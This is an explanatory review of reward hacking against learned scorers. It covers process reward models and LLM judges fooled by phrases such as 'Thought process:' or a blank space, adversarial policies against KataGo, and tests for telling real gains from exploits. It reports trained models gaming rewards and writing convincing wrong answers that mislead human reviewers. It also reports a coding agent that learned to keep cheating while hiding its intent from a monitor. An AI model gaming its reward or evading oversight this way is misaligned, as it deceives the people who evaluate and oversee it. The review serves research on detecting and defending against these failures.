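A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models for mathematics with a gradient attack, and two of them with ordinary training as well. The two Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the paper used the estimate at the last step as the solution's score. The Qwen model is meant to find the first wrong step, so the paper used the lowest step score.

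The gradient attack used eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, and searched for tokens that would raise the average score when added to all eight. It represented each added token as a mixture of the whole vocabulary, followed the gradient, and gradually forced every mixture towards a single token. Ordinary training used GRPO to update a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the same competition, with the scorer's output as the reward.

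| Scorer | Flawed solutions, original score | With 100 added tokens | Score reached by training | Accuracy under training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | Above 0.8 | 3–4% at its peak |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0% |

The smaller Skywork model failed both tests. The tokens found on the 2024 problems also worked on the 2025 competition, where they raised the average score of eight flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The policy trained against this model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, and rewording them removed part of its gain.

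Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the Qwen model resisted the gradient attack entirely, yet the policy trained against it reached the maximum score within 100 steps. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and answered with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The researchers attribute the resistance to the scoring rule, since raising one step's score could lower another's. But the attack left the score below its starting value of 0.66, which suggests that the optimizer failed, since some harmless string would probably have left the score almost unchanged. With one added token, the attack reached only 0.36, although the researchers could have tested every token in the vocabulary. The optimizer also seems to have failed on the larger Skywork model, where one added token lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.22 and 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50.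 The researchers used one random seed and 1,000 optimization steps, so a better search might well have broken both models.

Random tokens in the same position seem to have lowered the Qwen score even more than the optimized tokens did. Inserting almost any text between the question and the solution may have lowered the score, with the optimizer then partly reversing the drop.

The two searches also differed in what they could change. The gradient attack had to keep the flawed solution, so it could succeed against the Qwen model only by hiding an existing mistake, while the policy could discard the solution entirely. An attacker allowed to do the same could have submitted the policy's sentence without computing any gradient. The experiment therefore shows only that this policy could reach an exploit that this attack couldn't, not that training is a stronger search than a gradient attack.

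A test without any optimization had already hinted at the weakness. Removing the question and keeping the solution lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07 on average, while changing the numbers in the question lowered it by 0.85. The model could evidently detect a mismatch with the question but scored solutions almost as highly without one, so a sentence that would suit any problem was an obvious way to exploit it.

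As with the medical answers, whether this is an exploit depends on the reference. The sentence doesn't solve the problem, but the Qwen model learned to detect wrong steps, and the sentence contains none.

The policy also had little chance to improve by solving more problems correctly. Accuracy of 3% to 4% is about one of the competition's 30 problems, so training had very few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might have reached high scores this way, at least for a while.

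### An accident that became an attack

A year earlier, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had come across almost the same sentence by accident, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy model to answer questions, using the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. The judge received the question, a correct reference answer and the policy's response, and output YES or NO. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply.

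The researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's responses, even though it had the correct answers.

This was ordinary REINFORCE with a KL penalty, but the penalty coefficient was only 0.01. At that value, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies a response's odds by $e^{100}$ for each extra point of reward, so the penalty could do little to keep the policy from adopting the empty opening. That opening earned the point almost every time, while a real answer earned it only if the judge marked it as matching the reference.

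Zhao and colleagues then used such phrases as a deliberate attack. They submitted ten strings to other judges, each as a complete answer. The strings included these openings, the word "Solution" in four languages, punctuation marks and a single blank space. The table shows how often each judge accepted two of the phrases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and its highest acceptance rate for any of the ten strings on any of five datasets.

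| Judge | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 54% | 54% |
| o1 | 34% | 37% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 6% | 58% |

Phrases found using one judge often worked on judges from other companies, though not equally well. Claude rarely accepted either phrase on GSM8K, but it accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 58% of the problems in another math dataset. These judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

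Like the gymnastics summary, "Thought process:" was not an adversarial example under Gilmer and colleagues' definition when the policy produced it. It became one when the researchers submitted it to GPT-4o, although the text and the judges' mistake were the same both times.

The researchers then easily found more attacks by searching about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to the English phrases. One result, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half the GSM8K problems.

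They suspect that large judges sometimes ignore the response and instead solve the problem themselves, then compare their own answer with the reference. Consistent with this, removing the question from the judge's instructions cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and judges often need the question there to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

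Letting the judge reason first and take a majority vote of five was less reliable. On average across all the datasets, it lowered the 72B model's error rate from 67% to 51% but raised the rate for a 7B model in the same family from 13% to 40%.

### What retraining the scorer fixed

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues generated solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it as a wrong answer. A typical example was a statement that the solution would need the mode, median and average. They added these examples to 160,000 existing ones and trained two new judges, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On every dataset, each of the ten strings fooled the smaller judge at most 2.9% of the time and the larger one at most 5.4%. The new judges also agreed with human graders about as often as other good judges.

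Most of this large improvement over the 72B judge didn't come from the new examples. An earlier judge, built from the same 7B model and trained on the 160,000 existing examples alone, accepted the strings 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% at worst. The new examples reduced the average to 0.1%. The researchers didn't report a new reinforcement-learning run against the repaired judge. It withstands the phrases that the first policy found and others like them, but a new policy might find another way to fool it.

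Bukharin and colleagues did repeat the search. They added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, marking an Adv-RM response as the worse one in each pair. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The repair also helped ordinary training. With real preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a standard one. This is good evidence that the attack and ordinary overoptimization exploit related weaknesses, even though their outputs looked different. In the synthetic setting, however, the best quality that training reached rose only slightly, so the repair mostly delayed the decline.

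Results got worse when the researchers added many more than 1,000 attack examples, probably because the examples were too similar to one another. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training, and it can't find errors that both reward models share, because the models don't disagree on them.

It is encouraging that the attack stopped working, but the attack was fairly small. Training one adversarial policy took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, or 8 GPU-days. Researchers have used hundreds of times as much compute on a similar search in the board game Go, with less reassuring results.

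### Training against a frozen Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained policies to defeat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo was an opponent, not a scorer, but the policies were rewarded for beating it, so the win rate against KataGo can be treated as the proxy score and skill at Go as true quality.

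The adversary's training closely resembled KataGo's own. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. The adversary instead learned from games against fixed versions of KataGo, moving on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough. It could also run KataGo's network while planning its moves, but it had no access to the weights or gradients.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, after using 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

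A second adversary, trained against the corrected program, lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The second adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the GPU-days used to train KataGo.

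Yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues looked for this result because a policy that beat KataGo by playing better Go would have been an achievement rather than an attack. If the adversary had become generally stronger than KataGo, it should have beaten the amateurs easily.

The experiment only partly supports the conclusion that nearly the same algorithm produces a strong player when the opponent keeps learning and a player that exploits weaknesses when the opponent is frozen. The adversary also had far less training than KataGo, and the researchers started it from random weights partly to encourage it to find weaknesses. KataGo itself still had the ring weakness after all of its self-play training.

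Other networks also had the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and, playing without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

### Go defenses and new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This soon protected KataGo from the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the updated KataGo. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

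*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense after more than twice as much training on such positions. It also tested two other defenses. One alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

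| Defense | Positions examined per move | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% comes from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other adversaries in the table capture rings, which differ in size, shape and contents but would be about equally easy for a human to defend against.

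The defenses had some effect. During the nine rounds, each new version of the program soon learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time. The final adversary won 81% of games against the final version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that none of their defenses stopped an attacker who could train again.

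KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work. Ring-shaped groups are rare when the program plays itself and have an enormous number of variations, so it gets too little data to learn them well. An adversary needs only one variation that works. Once it finds one, it is under little pressure to find others, so each round of defensive training covers only a small part of the problem.

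This may also explain why reward models looked easier to repair. Bukharin and colleagues stopped when one search that used fairly little compute could no longer find errors, and Zhao and colleagues tested strings much like those in their training data. In both cases, a longer or different search might still find errors.

Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defense. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computing power. They also suggest no longer freezing the defender, so that it can keep learning while adversaries search for a weakness.

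## Tests for whether a score gain is real

The adversary that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs, so it evidently hadn't won by playing better Go. Developers who train a policy against a reward model need a similar check. They can use a second scorer, reword the output and score it again, examine the models' internal activity, consult human reviewers, or compare the output with something that doesn't depend on a learned model's judgment, such as a correct answer or a laboratory result. Each check assumes that exploits fail in some way that improvements don't.

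### What a pass is worth

Every test makes two kinds of error, because it passes some exploits and fails some improvements. Let $p$ be the share of score gains that are exploits, $t$ the share of exploits that pass the test, and $s$ the share of improvements that pass. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,s}.$$

Suppose half of all gains are exploits and 95% of real improvements pass a test. If 10% of exploits also pass, a gain that passes has a 10% chance of being an exploit. If 60% of exploits pass, that chance is 39%.

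| Exploits that pass | Chance of an exploit after a pass, if half of gains are exploits | The same, if 90% of gains are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% | 49% |
| 60% | 39% | 85% |
| 100% | 51% | 90% |

In the bottom row, a pass very slightly raises the probability that the gain is an exploit, because the test rejects a few real improvements and no exploits. A pass on the same test is much weaker evidence of a real improvement in the right-hand column, which could describe a policy that has trained for far too long.

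When the test is a second scorer, $t$ is the rate at which exploits transfer to it, which can vary widely. The phrase "Thought process:" fooled Claude Sonnet 4 on 3% of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o on 21% and Llama 3 70B on 87%. If half of gains are exploits, a gain that passes one of these judges would still have a 3%, 18% or 48% chance, respectively, of being an exploit.

Developers rarely know $t$ for the exploits that worry them. They can estimate it only from exploits that some check has already caught, so the estimate will probably be too low.

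### Second scorers

A second scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models differ when only the random seed changes. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data. The 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

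The researchers then had one reward model choose a response and the others score it. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the chooser scored the response higher than models from other runs did. Two scorers built on the same base model are therefore poor checks on each other, and sharing preference data seems to cause a similar problem. The researchers saw less overoptimization when they evaluated the trained policies with a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preferences than when they used PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't trained on those preferences.

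Developers can also combine several scorers in the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. A plain average doesn't stop a policy from exploiting one model that greatly overrates a response, so they also tried two cautious rules: taking the lowest of the five scores, and subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

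Choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses never led to overoptimization under either cautious rule, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning was harder to control, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to either cautious rule prevented overoptimization while barely reducing the improvement. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large, which eliminated much of the improvement.

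Eisenstein and colleagues found clearer limits. Averaging reward models from different pretraining runs raised the rate at which the selected summaries beat the original policy's from 85.3% to 90%, but every member of the ensemble rewarded the same five habits. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which presumably gave them fewer facts to get wrong.

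Part of the difference between the two papers may come from the standards they used to judge quality. Coste and colleagues defined quality by a gold reward model that had also labeled the training data. If that model scored lists too highly, more lists would have counted as an improvement.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how little extra judges help when their errors are correlated. If each of $J$ judges has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the error of their average score has variance

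$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number is equivalent to more than two. If the remaining error is normally distributed or has lighter tails, with variance $v$, choosing the highest-scoring of $K$ responses can overstate quality by up to about $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. With $\sigma = 1$ and $K = 1{,}000$, this limit is 3.7 points for one judge, 2.9 for five and 2.6 for an unlimited number.

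Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. Judge $j$'s score for a response $y$ is $q(y) + e_j(y)$, where $q$ is true quality and $e_j$ is the judge's error. Let $h(y)$ be any property of the response, such as whether it contains a list. If quality were $q + h$ and every judge's error were $e_j - h$, all the scores would be the same. The scores are therefore equally compatible with lists being good and with every judge overrating them. The earlier argument about a single frozen scorer thus applies to a panel of any size.

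Bukharin and colleagues found that greater disagreement between two reward models went with lower quality on the outputs of their attack (a correlation of −0.70), but not on ordinary responses (−0.05). They conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise.

The −0.70 correlation is less encouraging than it looks because the attack maximized the same measure of disagreement used to compute it. That measure was high when the second model gave a response a bad score, so the correlation indicates that the second model's bad scores were usually right. It doesn't measure how often an exploit gets high scores from both models. Bukharin and colleagues also didn't report the correlation for a policy over-optimized by ordinary training, which is where developers would most want to use the disagreement measure.

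### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Another test is to rewrite a response without changing its meaning and score it again. If quality depends only on meaning, and the rewrite preserves it, any change in score is a scoring error.

Tiwari and colleagues tried this on the policy they had trained against the smaller Skywork model, using problems from a later year of the same competition. The untrained policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246 and the trained policy's had 0.641. When a language model rephrased the trained policy's solutions, the average fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

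$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. But the policy's accuracy on its training problems stayed below 4%, so the part of the gain that survived rephrasing wasn't shown to be an improvement either. Rephrasing a wrong solution preserves its added length, extra equations and firm conclusion. The test can therefore show that some of a gain is spurious, but not that the rest is real.

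The 43% also lacks a control, because the paper doesn't report how rephrasing affected the scores of the untrained policy's solutions. If this scorer gives lower scores to rephrased text in general, part of the drop isn't due to training. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that this effect is small, though that is a different scorer. If the smaller model is similarly stable on ordinary text, its bias toward certain styles would have been very hard to detect before training. Developers should therefore run this test on the trained policy's own outputs.

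Good answers can also fail the test. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, searched for good responses that a reward model underrates. They used a policy that already gave good answers and built each response one token at a time. They chose only among the policy's most likely tokens, favoring those that lowered the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. In their illustration, a refusal to explain how to make a bomb gets a low score when the words "dangerous" and "bomb" appear in capitals. Random edits mostly failed to produce such cases, so an ordinary rewording will seldom make a good answer fail by accident. Averaging over several rewordings would make this rarer still.

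The opposite test damages the meaning and checks that the score falls. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted an unjustified assumption into solutions, the Qwen scorer's rating fell by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork model's fell by only 0.15. Wang and colleagues' method, Evaluator Stress Tests, makes both kinds of edit during training and flags score gains that come from formatting rather than content.

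Some exploits should pass both tests. The policy trained against the Qwen model answered every problem with a promise to solve it step by step. Somebody could phrase that promise in many other ways, and none would contain a solution or a mathematical error.

### Signs inside the models

A scorer or policy might process exploits differently from good responses, even when the text looks normal. Wang and colleagues review several methods that try to use this difference, including InfoRM, a reward model developed by Miao and colleagues. InfoRM is trained with an *information bottleneck*, which compresses each response into a small set of numbers meant to keep what helps predict people's preferences. Responses from an over-optimized policy tend to lie far from ordinary responses in this compressed space, and an index of the separation serves as a warning.

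Miao and colleagues also found a sign of reward hacking that takes less compute to measure. The total size of the activations in the policy's final layer drops sharply as reward hacking sets in. They connect the drop to the policy no longer using the details of the prompt and giving templated responses instead.

Both signs show that the policy has changed, but not that its responses have become worse. Geirhos and colleagues' image detector had the same limitation. An exploit made of common material, such as flattery or padding, might not look unusual.

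A probe trained to recognize false statements should come closer to measuring quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested one on two models that wrote flawed programs. Other researchers had trained the first model to insert flaws when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and earlier work had found that a probe of this kind could rank a flawed program from that model above a sound one 99.3% of the time. The second model had learned to write convincing but incorrect programs through reinforcement learning against an imperfect reward. On this model, the probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues tried to improve it.

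This is one of the few results in which a detector separates deliberate sabotage from the side effects of training, because it detects only the sabotage. A likely explanation is that a model trained to sabotage needs some internal signal for when to do it. The second model may never have represented its programs as wrong, which would leave the probe with no such signal to detect.

Internal signs may also stop working once developers act on them. Wang and colleagues point out that any measure used to stop training early, or added to the training objective, comes under the same optimization pressure as the reward. They describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a coding agent's written reasoning was good at catching it cheating. When training also penalized the agent for what the monitor caught, the agent could learn to keep cheating without revealing its intention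 in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues plausibly expect activations to be harder to disguise than text, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Selecting among runs can defeat a sign even if no run was trained on it. Suppose a sign catches 90% of the runs that end in exploits, and a developer tries 20 settings that all lead to exploits. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one run passes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, so a developer who keeps whichever run passes will probably keep an exploit.

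A reward model can also use the policy's hidden states. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a reward model the policy's final-layer activations as an extra input and updated a small part of the reward model after every training step. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chat responses and corrects for length, an 8-billion-parameter policy won 34.5% of comparisons after training with this method and 28.4% after ordinary training. With that part of the reward model frozen, the policy won only 24.4%, about the same as when random noise replaced the activations.

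That comparison doesn't show whether a detector would keep working if it were frozen, because the frozen version had never learned to use the activations. The updates also add no outside information, because for each prompt the method treats the response that the reward model scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, the update trains the reward model to prefer it.

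### Human reviewers

Reward models are often meant to imitate human judgment, so asking people seems a natural way to check a gain. It works if the reviewers can recognize a bad response in the time they have. Wen and colleagues tested whether reviewers can do this on tasks with known answers.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter language model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against one of two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and one trained on general chatbot preference data. In the other task, a similar model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing each problem's two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because their reviewers also relied on a few simple tests. The reward matched the reviewers' verdicts almost as well as the reviewers matched one another.

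The reviewers were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a response came from before or after training. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

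| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers as on the original's. They used all of their time on the story questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's flaws were less obvious. Both models invented evidence. The original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's included believable statistics. The trained model's arguments also no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Its incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so reviewers had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

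The share of exploits that pass a test can therefore change during training. Suppose half of all answers were wrong and reviewers accepted 95% of the correct ones. An approved answer would then have a 30% chance of being wrong if reviewers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers, and a 41% chance if they accepted 65.1%. No reviewer took part in the reinforcement learning, so training against a scorer with similar weaknesses was enough to make the human check less reliable.

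In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story during training, though the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models didn't receive the story at all. The policy therefore had almost no way to become more accurate, and the reward models could not have detected an improvement. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as intentional, though their paper doesn't mention it.

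Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the proxy score when Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer policy model and added step-by-step reasoning. They then restored the cuts to the story while keeping the other changes. The policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer declined as it had in the original setup. They interpret this as evidence that reward hacking had disappeared. Under the working definition of an exploit, however, a score that rises while accuracy stays flat is already a failure.

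The critique makes it doubtful that standard training misleads people as much as the table suggests, but it covered only the general reward model in detail and didn't repeat the human study. It doesn't undermine the result as a test of reviewers, who accepted more wrong answers after training even though they could consult the story. The experiment resembles Tiwari and colleagues' competition problems, which the policy could hardly ever solve, because a policy that can't raise its score by giving correct answers can raise it only by learning to make wrong answers convincing.

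*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern in a model trained on human feedback. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of the model's responses the highest rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, its responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't catch paltering, because every sentence may be true.

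### What "imperceptible" means for text

In an attack on an image classifier, people don't notice the change to the picture. A policy's text usually has no original to compare it with, so people can instead miss a fault in the text.

A fault could therefore count as imperceptible to a reviewer with a given amount of time and given tools if that reviewer accepts responses containing it about as often as sound ones. The time and tools then have roughly the same role as the limit $\epsilon$ has for images. An invented statistic about a long article may be imperceptible to someone with three minutes but obvious to someone who searches the article for the number. A program that fails only on large inputs may pass ten minutes of testing by a student but immediately fail a full set of tests.

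This definition also makes it possible to formalize a non-robust feature of text, which previously lacked a clear set of allowed changes. The set could contain every edit that leaves a given reviewer's verdict the same. But the set would then depend on the reviewer, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that optimization moves outputs toward whatever that reviewer misses.

### Answers, proofs and measurements

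The most informative tests use a reference that doesn't share the scorer's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues made such a comparison by training the same kinds of policy on actual correctness instead of a proxy. Correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled reviewers far less often.

A check against known answers is reliable only if the answers are right and cover what people care about. Wang and colleagues note that rewarding only the final answer lets a policy guess and then invent the reasoning. Incomplete tests can also mislead. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

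Even a perfect check can miss a problem if it covers too few outputs. With 250 questions, as in that study, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small real gain can easily go unnoticed. If an exploit appears in 1% of responses, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 reduces that chance to 5%.

Developers who lack an answer key often use a stronger judge as the reference. Afrin and Shihab show that the reference's own random errors then look exactly like an error shared by all the other judges. An analyst can remove this effect by using two references whose errors are independent and considering only the errors that appear relative to both. Afrin and Shihab consider independence most believable when the references work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

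A policy can't pass a proof checker such as Lean by being persuasive, because the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. It can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. If the policy also translates the problem into formal language, it can pass by proving something easier. The formal statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so an expert can often check it by hand.

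Protein design is an unusually direct test of what optimization against a frozen network produces, because researchers can make the resulting protein and measure it. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) used trRosetta, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They began with random sequences, for which the network predicted almost no definite structure, and repeatedly mutated them, favoring changes that made the predicted structure more distinct from an average background. Nguyen and colleagues had used a similar procedure to evolve images of static that a classifier confidently labeled as a digit.

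The researchers had bacteria produce 129 of the resulting proteins. Of these, 27 formed single molecules with spectra consistent with the predicted shapes. The researchers determined the detailed structures of three, and all three closely matched the predictions. At least some of the gain in score was therefore real. The other 102 may not have been exploits, since bacteria can fail to produce a protein for reasons unrelated to the network's prediction.

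A later experiment with a stronger predictor came closer to separating the two. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, searched for sequences that AlphaFold2 confidently predicted would form symmetrical structures. Most of the proteins were insoluble. The researchers then kept the predicted shapes but used another network, ProteinMPNN, to write new sequences for them, and most of the new proteins were soluble. This resembles rewording a response while keeping its meaning, except that the researchers could test the result in a laboratory. The search had apparently found shapes that real proteins can adopt, along with sequences that exploited AlphaFold2's errors.

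Designers now routinely combine these steps. BindCraft, which Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues describe in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), follows AlphaFold2's gradient, as a white-box attacker would, to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. It then redesigns part of each sequence with ProteinMPNN and discards designs that fail further computer checks. In laboratory tests, between 10% and 100% of the designs worked, depending on the target.

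Laboratory tests can also miss problems, because each test covers only the property someone chose to measure. A protein that folds as predicted may do nothing useful, and one that attaches to its target may also attach to many other molecules.
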